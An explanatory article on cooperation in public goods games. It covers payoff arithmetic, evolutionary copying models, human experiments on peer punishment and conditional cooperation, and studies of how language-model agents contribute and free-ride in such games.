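# Sustaining cooperation in public goods games: punishment and prior commitments

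## The public goods game and the incentive to free-ride

The public goods game is a standard economics experiment for studying cooperation in groups. Each member of a group receives a sum of money and decides, privately and at the same time as the others, how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a fixed factor and shares the result equally among all members, including those who put in nothing. The group earns most when everybody contributes everything, but each member earns more by free-riding, which means keeping the money and still taking a share of what the others put in.

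Many real situations have this structure. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, give the example of a queue, where everyone gains from the order but each person would wait less by pushing in. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, describe a similar problem in software, where many AI assistants share an online service of limited capacity. Each assistant serves its own user best by using the service heavily, but if too many do so, it slows down for everyone.

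### Payoffs

Suppose that N members each start with an endowment y. A member who contributes g, in a group whose contributions add up to G, earns

y − g + (r/N) × G

where r is the multiplier applied to the pool. The fraction r/N is the marginal per capita return, the amount that every member, the contributor included, gets back from one unit in the pool. Fehr and Gächter used groups of four, an endowment of 20 tokens and a marginal per capita return of 0.4, which makes r equal to 1.6. If members contribute either all 20 tokens or none, there are five possible outcomes:

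| Contributors in the group | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |

Each player earns 32 if all four contribute and keeps 20 if none does. If only one free-rides, that player keeps 20 and collects 24 from the pool, for a total of 44, while the three contributors earn 24 each.

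A self-interested member contributes nothing because each token contributed returns only 0.4 of a token to the contributor, a loss of 0.6 regardless of what the other three do. A choice that is best whatever the others do is called dominant, and contributing nothing is dominant whenever the multiplier r is smaller than N. But the same token returns 0.4 to each of the four members, 1.6 in total, and the group gains whenever r is larger than 1. The dilemma therefore exists only when r is between 1 and N. Below 1, contributions reduce the group's total, so nobody should contribute. Above N, a contributor gets back more than the whole token, so self-interest is enough to motivate contributions.

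Repeating the game does not change the prediction if players care only about their own money, know this of each other, and know which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to contribute in the final round, so nothing players do in the round before can change what happens in it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fehr and Gächter used this prediction of zero contributions as the benchmark for their ten-round experiments. Real people contribute more than that, especially in the early rounds.

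### Competition within groups and between them

In every row of the table that has both kinds of member, the free-rider finishes 20 tokens ahead of the contributor, because both draw the same share from the pool but only the contributor has put tokens in. But each member of a group in which everyone contributes ends with 32 tokens, 12 more than each member of a group in which nobody does. Free-riding therefore helps a member finish ahead of the others in the group, but a group that wants to finish ahead of other groups needs its members to contribute. The outcome of this conflict between competition and collaboration depends a good deal on whether members compare themselves with others in their own group or with other groups.

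Willis and colleagues simulated that dependence. They had three language models write strategies for the game under either a "collective" or a "selfish" instruction, and gave the strategies to 512 simulated users. The users played in random groups with a multiplier of 2, then tended to copy the set-ups of users who had earned more. In groups of four, 40% of users ended with the collective instruction, and the population achieved 65% of the possible gain in earnings. In groups of 64, the figures were 11% and 4%. Willis and colleagues think the likely reason is that small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective assistants. These groups earn so much more than the rest that the collective instruction can spread, even though its users mostly earn less than selfish users in mixed groups. But the private incentive to free-ride was also much stronger in the large groups, because with the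 multiplier fixed at 2, the marginal per capita return falls from 0.5 in a group of four to about 0.03 in a group of 64.

### Contributions and welfare

In the basic game, welfare, meaning the group's total earnings, rises with contributions. Each token contributed in the example adds 0.6 to the group's total, so welfare can be worked out from contributions alone. This is no longer true once a scheme for raising contributions has costs of its own. Welfare must then be measured as total earnings after all fees, fines and punishment costs.

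Fehr and Gächter's punishment rule shows that a group can contribute a lot and still earn little. In some of their sessions, members saw what each of the others had contributed and could then pay to assign punishment points, each of which removed a tenth of the target's earnings from that round. Suppose the three contributors in the example each assign two points to the lone free-rider, which costs each of them 2 tokens. The free-rider loses 60% of 44 tokens and ends with 17.6, while the contributors end with 22 each. Contributions are still three quarters of the maximum, but the group's total has dropped from 116 to 83.6, hardly more than the 80 it would have had if nobody had contributed. Punishment may still raise earnings in later rounds. A free-rider who expects to be punished this way does better to contribute and earn 32, and a group that contributes fully without having to punish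 anyone earns 128. To tell whether punishment leaves the group better off overall, one has to measure earnings as well as contributions.

In the largest experiment on this point, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants. The versions came in pairs that differed only in whether members could punish. They measured welfare by normalized efficiency, a scale of group earnings on which 0 is what the group would earn if nobody contributed and 1 is what it would earn if everybody did. The punished group above scores 0.075 on this scale. In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment but lowered normalized efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second, preregistered wave, contributions were again higher with punishment, at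 82% against 74%. Efficiency fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop just short of conventional statistical significance. These are averages over very different settings, and in some of them punishment raised welfare considerably.

### Two remedies

A member of the example group gains 12 tokens by free-riding instead of contributing, whatever the others do, so contributing becomes the better choice if free-riding carries an expected loss of more than 12 tokens. Punishment imposes that loss after the move. Either other members pay to reduce a free-rider's earnings (peer punishment), or a common body levies a fine (institutional punishment). A prior commitment arranges the loss before play, through an agreement to contribute with a penalty for breaking it. Members can propose such an agreement to each other at their own expense or leave a third party to arrange it. *Centralized versus Personalized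 Commitments and Their Influence on Cooperation in Group Interactions* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2017) compares these two options. Punishment and prior commitments both create a new chance to free-ride, because somebody has to pay for the punishment or for setting up the agreement, and each member would rather somebody else did.

### How the evolutionary models work

Much of the theory of these remedies, especially commitments, comes from evolutionary game theory. In its models, successful behaviour spreads through a population, either because successful individuals have more offspring or, in the interpretation that matters for human groups, because others imitate them. Players need not work out their best choice. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) reviews the mathematics.

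Han and colleagues' version is typical. Each of Z agents carries one fixed strategy, such as "always contribute". Random groups of N agents play the game, which gives each strategy an average payoff. Then one agent, A, compares its payoff with that of another, B, and adopts B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (B's payoff − A's payoff)))

Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took this S-shaped curve from statistical physics. The number β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0, payoffs are irrelevant and A copies the other player with probability 1/2. As β grows, A becomes almost certain to copy a player who earns more and to ignore one who earns less.

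Take the values that Han and colleagues use: groups of five, a multiplier of 3, a contribution of 1, a population of 100 and β = 0.25. Let the population hold only contributors and free-riders. Averaged over all the groups that could form, a free-rider's lead over a contributor is

1 − (r/N) × (Z − N)/(Z − 1) = 1 − 0.6 × 95/99 ≈ 0.42

and it is the same whatever the mix of the two strategies. A contributor who looks at a free-rider therefore switches with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.25 × 0.42)), or about 0.53. A free-rider who looks at a contributor switches with probability 0.47.

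This seemingly slight bias operates at every comparison. Suppose a single agent in a population of contributors switches to free-riding at random. Its fixation probability is the probability that its strategy eventually takes over the whole population. This would be 1/Z, or 1% here, if payoffs had no effect, but the bias raises it to about 10%. For a single contributor among free-riders, the fixation probability is roughly three in a million.

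The models usually also assume that random switches are rare, so that one newcomer's strategy has either taken over or died out before the next appears. The population is then uniform almost all the time and occasionally jumps from one uniform state to another. The fixation probabilities determine how often each jump occurs. The main output of these models is the stationary distribution, which is the long-run share of time the population spends in each uniform state. In the example, the population spends about 36,000 times as long in universal free-riding as in universal contribution. With five strategies there are five uniform states, and the calculation is otherwise the same. A result of "90% contributors" therefore means that the population spends 90% of the time in universal contribution, not that nine people out of ten contribute at any given time.

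To find out which of two strategies wins there is a shortcut. Strategy A is risk-dominant over strategy B if a single A-player is more likely to take over a population of B-players than the reverse. Write A(k) for what an A-player earns in a group containing k A-players, and B(k) for what a B-player earns in that group. In a large population, and for any β above zero, A is risk-dominant when

A(1) + A(2) + … + A(N) ≥ B(0) + B(1) + … + B(N − 1)

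The two sides of the inequality are the column sums of the four-member table. Contributors' earnings add up to 8 + 16 + 24 + 32 = 80 and free-riders' to 20 + 28 + 36 + 44 = 128, so free-riding is risk-dominant. In general, the contributors' sum reaches the free-riders' only when r is at least N, which is also when contributing nothing stops being the dominant choice. A fine or a fee changes the table's entries, and the inequality then gives the size of fine that would make contributing risk-dominant.

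### What the models can and cannot show

Players who copy whoever earns more can end up free-riding even when contributing would pay them more. If the whole population is a single group, so that Z equals N, the multiplier drops out of the formula for the free-rider's lead, and the free-rider leads by the full contribution however productive the pool is. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) proves more generally that if every free-rider earns more than every contributor in the same population, the common copying rules, with random switches that favour neither side, cannot keep the average share of contributors above one half. This holds even when r is larger than N. With a multiplier of 6 in the four-member game, for example, a member who contributes 20 tokens gets 30 back and so gains 10, but a free-rider in the same group still earns 20 more, and the others copy the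 free-rider. The average share of contributors can exceed one half if players instead compare their earnings with what they themselves would have earned by acting differently.

So the size of the population relative to the group is worth checking first in such a model. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five commercial language models play a related game, in which six players must fill a pool to a target or risk losing their savings, and fed the payoffs into the copying rule. When a single group of six made up the entire population, selection favoured the model that contributed least relative to the others in its group. At a 90% risk of loss, groups under this selection reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30, spread over random groups, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly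 its fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high.

Interpreting β requires similar care, because its effect depends on the unit of payoff. Huynh and colleagues and Willis and colleagues both set β to 1. In Huynh and colleagues' model, each player starts with 40 units, and a lead of five units makes copying 99% likely. Willis and colleagues rescale payoffs to run from 0 to 1, so even the largest possible lead makes copying only 73% likely.

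The copying rule is about half right as a description of people. In the experiments in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, participants tended to imitate neighbours who earned more, and did so more often when the gap was larger. They also changed strategy spontaneously, when no neighbour was doing anything different, at a rate that declined over time but stayed substantial. This contradicts the assumption, needed for the stationary distribution, that such switches are rare. In *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory*, Traulsen and Glynatsi (2023) conclude that researchers should not compare levels of cooperation in simulations and experiments without also comparing how the players in each revise their strategies. The models do show which behaviour imitation favours given these strategies and payoffs, but the result depends heavily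 on β and on which strategies are included. Huynh and colleagues found that the winning strategies could change when they removed one of the candidates or made selection weak.

AI agents themselves may hardly respond to payoffs, so the copying rule may not describe them well. Four of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested contributed about as much when the risk of loss was zero, and contributing could only cost them money, as when it was high. Three of the five mostly gave the right answer when asked which course paid better at a given level of risk, but their contributions stayed nearly the same. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) accordingly uses the copying model only as a baseline for comparison with language models' behavior. The rule is more plausible for the people who choose among agents and drop the ones that earn too little. Willis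 and colleagues have this process in mind, but they call even that analysis "structural rather than predictive" because it leaves out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and every other reason for preferring an assistant besides its earnings.

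## Measuring what members contribute when no rule is in place

A scheme should be credited only with contributions that members would not have made anyway. A designer therefore needs a baseline, which is what the same kind of group contributes in the same game, over the same number of rounds, with no punishment and no agreement. A figure from another experiment can't serve as this baseline because contributions differ too much between experiments. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Zelmer (2003) in which people contributed 37.7% of their endowment on average. In the first wave of Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, people who could not punish contributed 73%, almost twice as much.

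### How contributions fall

People usually contribute roughly half their endowment at first and less in later rounds. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) had 140 students in Zurich play ten rounds of the four-member game from the first section. A computer reshuffled the groups every round, so players had little reason to try to impress each other. Contributions averaged 8 tokens in the first round and declined in all six sessions. A straight line fitted to the data falls from 7.7 tokens in round one to about 2 in round ten. The groups achieved about 40% of the possible gain in earnings at the start and about 10% at the end.

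Because contributions decline without a rule, a scheme that holds them at 8 tokens for ten rounds has a substantial effect, even though they never rise. The decline also makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable. Andreoni (1988), whose result Fischbacher and Gächter discuss, found that restarting the game was enough to revive cooperation. If an experimenter runs ten rounds without a rule and then introduces one, part of any increase in contributions may come from the restart. To separate the two effects, the experimenter can restart a second set of groups at the same time without the rule.

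### Conditional cooperation

Many people are willing to contribute if others do. To measure this directly, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked 44 students to make two decisions in a game they would play only once. Each student first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table stating how much they would contribute if the other three players gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token and so on up to 20.

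A die roll then picked one member of each group whose table would count, while the other three made their ordinary contributions. If those three had put in 4, 6 and 8 tokens, the fourth member contributed the amount he or she had written for an average of 6. Any line of the table could cost a student real money, so the students had a reason to take every line seriously. There was only one round, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. A player who cares only about money should write 0 on every line.

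Thirteen of the 44 students did that. Twenty-two were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more, though most gave somewhat less than the others did. Four of them matched the others exactly, and only 12% of the amounts that conditional cooperators wrote down exceeded the others' average. Another six students roughly matched the others' contributions up to 10 tokens, but gave less and less as the others' contributions rose beyond that. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

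Of the 140 students who filled in the same table in the later experiment, 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free-riders. Fischbacher and Gächter also asked them in every round to guess what the others would contribute, and paid them a little for accuracy. Each new guess was close to a weighted average of the student's previous guess (57%) and what the others had just contributed (about 42%). The researchers could then use the tables and guesses to simulate the game under different assumptions and find out what causes contributions to decline.

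Growing pessimism does not explain the decline in contributions. When simulated players updated their guesses as the students did but contributed exactly what they guessed others would, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens. Contributions fell when the players instead followed the students' actual tables. They fell nearly as fast when every player followed the same average table, which left no outright free-riders in the group.

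The average table is close to a straight line, with a contribution of about 1 token plus 0.425 of whatever the others give. If everyone follows it and expects the others to repeat their last contribution, an average of 8 tokens falls to 4.4 in the second round and 2.8 in the third, then levels off at about 1.7. The real decline was slower because people's expectations lag behind what they see. Free-riders speed up the decline, but contributions would fall even if a designer screened out all of them.

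### The confusion objection

Some economists and biologists doubt that these experiments measure willingness to cooperate. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, argue that people differ in how well they understand the game, and that misunderstanding can look like cooperation. Their main evidence comes from people who played with computers instead of other people, so their contributions benefited nobody else. About half of them still filled in the table like conditional cooperators.

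The same objection can explain the decline. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, contributions fell most when participants could see their own payoffs, whether or not they could also see what their groupmates contributed. People would behave this way if they were gradually learning that contributing costs them money. More than half of the participants also said they were trying to make as much money as possible for themselves.

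Wang and colleagues replied with a version of the computer experiment in which participants had to answer every quiz question correctly before starting. Only 2.5% of participants in one study and 4% in another then misjudged which contribution would maximize their own earnings. Wang and colleagues concluded that confusion cannot explain cooperation. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, object that 74% of participants in the second study still answered incorrectly when asked whether the amount that earns a player most depends on what the others contribute, which it does not. Some may have thought that their own contribution could influence the others' in the same round. Strømland and colleagues also point to a much larger experiment with 2,042 people, about 40% of whom failed a comprehension question after passing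 a quiz.

Having people play with computers does not isolate confusion either. Participants in *Sharing money with humans versus computers* who gave money to a computer reported acting as if they were playing with people. But how much they gave to a computer also predicted how much they gave to people, and the researchers concluded that both confusion and concern for others lead people to give. That seems the most reasonable interpretation, because it is hard to explain renewed contributions after a restart by learning alone, or wrong answers about how to earn the most by concern for others.

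Confused members may contribute less as they learn, with or without a scheme, which is a practical problem for designers. It helps to let people practise before measuring anything, and to ask both kinds of comprehension question afterwards rather than rely on a quiz at the start.

### How widely AI agents differ

A single figure like Zelmer's would be of little use for AI agents, because they differ far more from one another. Affonso tested 25 language models on 38 games, ten of which measured cooperation. Three of the ten were public goods games, four were variants of the prisoner's dilemma (in essence the same dilemma for two players), and the rest were similar problems of shared costs or crowding. In these ten games, the share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models scored similarly in games where players gain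 by coordinating their choices.

The two extremes can't be compared as precisely as the 48-fold figure implies. GPT-5 Nano and 15 other models, mostly cheaper ones, played against one another as well as against opponents that followed fixed rules. Claude Opus 4.6 and eight other leading models played only against the fixed-rule opponents, and only once in each condition. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difference in opponents.

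Comparisons among the 16 cheaper models avoid this problem, and the differences are still large. Cooperation rose from 8.3% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. A model update could therefore switch a group of agents from mostly cooperating to mostly free-riding, or the reverse, so the designer has to measure the baseline again whenever the model changes.

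Averages can also hide when an agent cooperates, and with whom. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its choices through round nine, then in none in round ten, the announced last round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round. It cooperated in 93% of cases when its partner had just cooperated, but in only 4.5% when its partner had not. An agent like this would look like a free-rider in an uncooperative group. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated whatever its partner did, so more cooperative partners would not help.

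### Training and the length of the record

Part of the variation between models comes from training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then train it further on people's preferences or on rewards. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared these three stages in seven families of small, freely available models. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds, seeing only the last two rounds in some runs and up to the last 40 in others.

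With the longer record and a marginal per capita return of 0.4, models trained only to predict text contributed 57% of the time in the public goods game, compared with 34% for fine-tuned models and 31% for those with further training. Across six games with two possible moves, showing 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the models trained only to predict text, 8 in the fine-tuned models and 11 in those with further training. Most of the extra decline was present after fine-tuning, and the difference between the last two stages is too uncertain to support a conclusion.

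Liu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop similar to the one among conditional cooperators. When an agent stops contributing after a partner has withheld, the partner then has a worse record to respond to, and if neither readily starts again, both stop contributing. They tested the effect of the record separately by giving models saved histories from earlier games. Fine-tuned models contributed about 16 percentage points less often when they could see the history than when they could not. The effect was almost the same whether the prompt announced a last round or said that another was likely.

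The text predictors contributed more than the other models, but their contributions fell only from 60% to 57% when the return dropped from 0.8 to 0.4. They may be responding to very little in the game, so their higher contributions should not be taken as a sign that they are better cooperators. The other models reacted more to the return.

A designer who tests agents with a short memory and then deploys them with a long one may thus set the baseline too high. Testing only a single decision can have the same effect. In a one-off public goods game, the models with further training contributed almost 9 percentage points more often than the fine-tuned ones. Over 200 rounds, that difference disappeared on average, though results varied widely across the seven model families.

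### Why cooperation among copies is weak evidence

Liu and colleagues' agents played only with copies of themselves. This makes it easy to measure how a group behaves but hard to tell why its members contribute. Huynh and colleagues examined this problem with the six-player target game mentioned earlier.

Each player starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 of them into the pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, they lose everything with probability p. If they split the target equally, each player contributes 20 units, or 2 per round.

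Contributing does not always benefit this group. If everyone pays an equal share, each player keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average. The two are equal at p = 1/2. Below that level of risk, the group earns most on average by contributing nothing, and at p = 0 every unit in the pool is lost. Above it, the group earns most on average by hitting the target exactly.

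The researchers filled all six seats with copies of one model and ran the game at 11 levels of risk, from 0 to 1. Four of the five models contributed about 20 units per player at every level above zero. The table gives their results, along with contributions at zero risk under a second prompt that told each player to care only about its own money. A group that always made the best choice would have averaged 25.5 units per player.

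| Model | Contribution at zero risk | Same, told to care only about own money | Games reaching the target | Average expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% | 5.0 |

Six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents cooperated perfectly at 90% risk. They did exactly the same at 10% risk, where it cost them 16 units each compared with contributing nothing. A test only at high risk, with only copies as partners, would not show whether an agent weighs the risk or contributes 2 units every round out of habit. Copies share the same habits, so no partner does anything unexpected that would reveal the difference. Contributing 2 units is also an easy default to take from the rules, because 120 units divided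 among six players and ten rounds is 2 units each per round.

The share of games that reach the target is also a poor measure of welfare. Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite both reached it every time, but Grok's copies kept a quarter as much as Gemini's because they continued contributing after the pool was full. Qwen3-235B failed because almost all of its copies contributed nothing in the tenth round, after contributing steadily for nine.

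### Tests to run before adding a rule

The most obvious test is to vary the stakes. In the original human version of this game, half the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%. But people, like AI agents, can also fail to respond to changes in the stakes. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, people did not contribute significantly more when the return on contributions was higher. Contributing the same amount at different stakes also doesn't prove that an agent ignores them, since a very cautious player might contribute 20 units to avoid even a small chance of losing everything.

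The designer should include a case where contributing is pointless. At zero risk, neither caution nor concern for the group gives anyone a reason to contribute, yet every model except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed about as much as usual. Agents like these could make almost any scheme look successful, because they might sign an agreement and keep to it when they would have contributed just as much without one.

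Experiments should also vary how they word the agent's goal. Huynh and colleagues' standard prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach the target, but didn't state the player's own goal. Neutral language made little difference to most models. When the prompt added that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed almost nothing at zero risk, but still contributed about 20 units at 10% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna then responded strongly to the size of the risk, contributing 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%. The researchers did not test a prompt telling agents to maximize the group's earnings. A designer should include one, because otherwise the results can't show whether the agents reacted to having a clear goal or to having a selfish one.

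Pairing an agent with scripted partners, which follow a fixed rule, shows how it responds to others. The agent does best to contribute nothing if its five partners never contribute, because the group cannot reach the target, or if they always contribute 4 units, because the group reaches it without the agent's help. No model consistently contributed nothing, but an agent that does not know its partners are scripted may have good reason to contribute at first and see what they do.

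Contributions made after the outcome is settled are harder to justify. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna almost stopped contributing at that point, while Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 contributed a further 8 to 16 units per game on average. Arithmetic errors may explain some of this, since the prompt listed past contributions without adding them up. The models played perfectly in 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the best choice happened to be the equal share.

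Finally, agents that will interact with other models once deployed should be tested with them. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but five copies grouped with one Qwen3-235B fell short in 19 of 30 games, usually because a single contribution was missing in the last round. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which tend to contribute slightly more than their share, did much better with a Qwen3-235B member. But GPT-5.6 Luna free-rode on generous partners. In a group with five copies of Grok 4.20, it contributed 10.5 units, about half of what it contributed among its own copies.

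## Letting members punish one another

Peer punishment adds a second stage to every round, in which members see what each of the others gave and can pay to reduce anyone's earnings. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the target. Members chose their punishments at the same time and never learned who had punished them.

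### What a punishment costs the group

In the group of four where three members contribute all 20 tokens and the fourth contributes nothing, the free-rider has 44 tokens before any punishment and each contributor has 24. If each contributor spends 2 tokens on punishment, the free-rider loses 18 and ends with 26. The free-rider would have earned 32 by contributing, so free-riding is no longer profitable.

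Nobody receives the deducted tokens, so the group as a whole loses 24 tokens, the 6 spent on punishing and the 18 deducted. If the free-rider reacts by contributing fully, the group earns 12 more tokens in each later round than it otherwise would have. Recovering the loss takes two such rounds, so a punishment in the last round or the one before it leaves the group with fewer tokens overall.

Over a whole game, punishment raises welfare when

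(r − 1) × extra contributions > (cost + deduction) × number of punishment points

where each point here costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3. With a multiplier of 1.6, every point has to bring in more than 6.7 extra tokens of contributions. With a multiplier of 3.2, anything above 1.8 tokens would be enough.

### The early results

Fehr and Gächter tested whether people would pay to punish. Their 112 students in Zurich played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In some sessions a computer reshuffled the groups every round, and in others the same four people stayed together. The screen listed the other members' contributions in a new random order each round, so nobody could build up a reputation. Larger punishments cost disproportionately more. Giving one person two punishment points cost 2 tokens, but giving ten, enough to wipe out that person's earnings for the round, cost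 30. By the backward reasoning described earlier, players who care only about money would never pay to punish, so the threat of punishment would deter nobody and contributions would stay at zero.

The table shows what the students contributed, in tokens out of 20.

| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
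| Reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

When players in the stable groups could punish one another, 82.5% of them contributed everything they had in the last round. When the same people could not punish, 53% contributed nothing in the last round.

A restart effect does not explain the difference, because in sessions that began with punishment, contributions dropped as soon as the researchers removed the option. Players also had less information in the half without punishment, where they learned only the group's total. But when Fehr and Gächter ran extra sessions without punishment and showed players every member's contribution, this did not change how much they contributed.

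Punishment mostly went to the players who gave least. In the stable groups, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which removed about two thirds of that round's earnings. Players who had held something back and were then punished raised their next contribution in 89% of cases. People also punished strangers they were very unlikely to meet again. Results were similar in sessions where no two players ever met twice, so punishers there could not have been trying to get better treatment for themselves later. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to contributors' anger at free-riding, and we can't infer from that whether an AI agent would punish.

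Punishment improved earnings less than it improved contributions. In the stable groups, it lowered earnings for the first three rounds and raised them from the fourth, with a gain of about 20% by the tenth. In the reshuffled groups, earnings were higher only in the last two rounds, even though contributions had tripled.

### Punishing the contributors

The Zurich results suggested that people will punish free-riders without being told to. Herrmann and colleagues found that whether they do depends on where they live. They ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, in stable groups of four that played ten rounds with punishment and ten without.

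In all 16 cities, people paid to punish members who had contributed less than they had. In some cities, they spent about as much on punishing members who had contributed the same or more. Herrmann and colleagues call the second kind antisocial punishment. It was most common in Muscat and Athens and least common in Boston. Average contributions ranged across cities from 4.9 to 11.5 tokens without punishment and from about 6 to 18 tokens with it. When punishment was allowed, people contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment.

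Antisocial punishment wastes tokens and also weakens the deterrent to free-riding. That deterrent depends on the difference between the expected fine for withholding and the expected fine for contributing. If free-riders lose 18 tokens and contributors lose 6, the difference is 12, which equals what a member gains by withholding. Punishment then no longer deters free-riding, even though free-riders lose as much as before. Consistent with this, low contributors responded less to being punished in cities with more antisocial punishment, and in five of the 16 cities their contributions did not rise significantly afterwards.

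Herrmann and colleagues suggest that players punish contributors out of revenge. Players do not know who punished them, but they can guess that it was the high contributors. In the pooled data, players who had received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next. Hiding punishers' names therefore does not fully protect them from retaliation.

*Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021) disputes this explanation. Of the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment, only Samara and Seoul showed a statistically significant link between punishment received and antisocial punishment given. In a new experiment with 192 students in Haifa, people punished contributors about as much when they would never meet the same player again as when they stayed in one group. Very few people punished only contributors. Most of those who punished contributors also punished free-riders,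 as if they objected to anyone whose contribution differed from their own.

Revenge probably still explains some of the behaviour, because the link was positive in 15 of the 16 cities and a single city's sample may be too small to establish it. But antisocial punishment may continue even when free-riders have no past punishments to avenge. Herrmann and colleagues also found more of it in countries where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation, such as disapproval of tax evasion, are weak. A designer can't change either by adjusting the rules of the game.

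### Who pays for the punishment

Even well-aimed punishment costs the punisher. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) studied this cost with 104 people in Boston. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so each player faced one partner instead of a group. After every round there was a 75% chance of another. Players could cooperate by paying 1 unit to give the partner 2 units in one version and 3 in the other, or defect by taking 1 unit from the partner. Some could also punish by paying 1 unit to make the partner lose 4.

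The option to punish raised cooperation from 21% to 52% of decisions in the first version and from 43% to 60% in the second. Average earnings did not change significantly in either. Players who punished more earned less, and the five highest earners in the first version never punished. When a partner defected, high earners tended to defect in return, while low earners tended to punish, so bad luck with partners does not seem to explain the difference in earnings.

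Withholding cooperation works better between two players than in a group. With a single partner, it hurts only that partner. A member of a public goods game who stops contributing in protest also hurts everyone who did contribute, and conditional cooperators among them may then cut their own contributions. Members can instead aim punishment at individual free riders. Dreber and colleagues' players also couldn't cooperate and punish in the same round, whereas members of a public goods game can. Their result is good evidence that punishing is costly to the individual, but weaker evidence that a group would do better without it.

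Because punishing costs tokens, members can also free-ride on punishment. In the example, each contributor spends 2 tokens to punish the free-rider. If that makes the free-rider contribute 20 tokens in the next round, every member receives 8 tokens from the pool, including any who did not pay for the punishment. A member gains by paying if their 2 tokens are needed to change the free-rider's behavior, but gains more if the others' punishment is enough. A member who contributes to the pool but leaves the punishing to others is called a second-order free-rider.

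It takes only one to undo the deterrent here. Suppose that two contributors spend 2 tokens each and the third spends nothing:

| Member | Before punishment | After punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Free-rider | 44 | 32 |
| Second-order free-rider | 24 | 24 |
| Each punisher | 24 | 22 |

The free-rider now ends with 32 tokens, the same as they would by contributing, so they have no reason to change. The two punishers can make free-riding the worse choice again by spending more, but then they fall further behind the member who spends nothing on punishment.

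In an evolutionary model where players copy whoever earns more, punishers slowly disappear. They earn less than second-order free-riders whenever there is somebody to punish. If everyone contributes, both types earn 32 tokens, so either can replace the other by chance. Eventually there may be too few punishers left to deter the next free-rider. Even when all three contributors punish, the free-rider ends with 26 tokens and each contributor with 22, so a player who copies the highest earner will copy the free-rider. Each contributor would have to spend more than 2.5 tokens on punishment to end with more than the free-rider.

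People are less calculating than this. *Punishment Strategies across Societies* reports that in Boston, where Herrmann and colleagues' participants contributed most, 41% never punished anyone and 45% punished only free-riders. Both kinds of player contributed 18.4 tokens on average. If 45% of a population will punish free-riders, a free-rider in a random group of four has about an 83% chance of being grouped with at least one punisher. Some of the 41% may have been willing to punish but had no occasion to, since almost everybody around them contributed. A group can evidently sustain cooperation despite many second-order free-riders, provided the remaining members are willing to spend enough on punishment.

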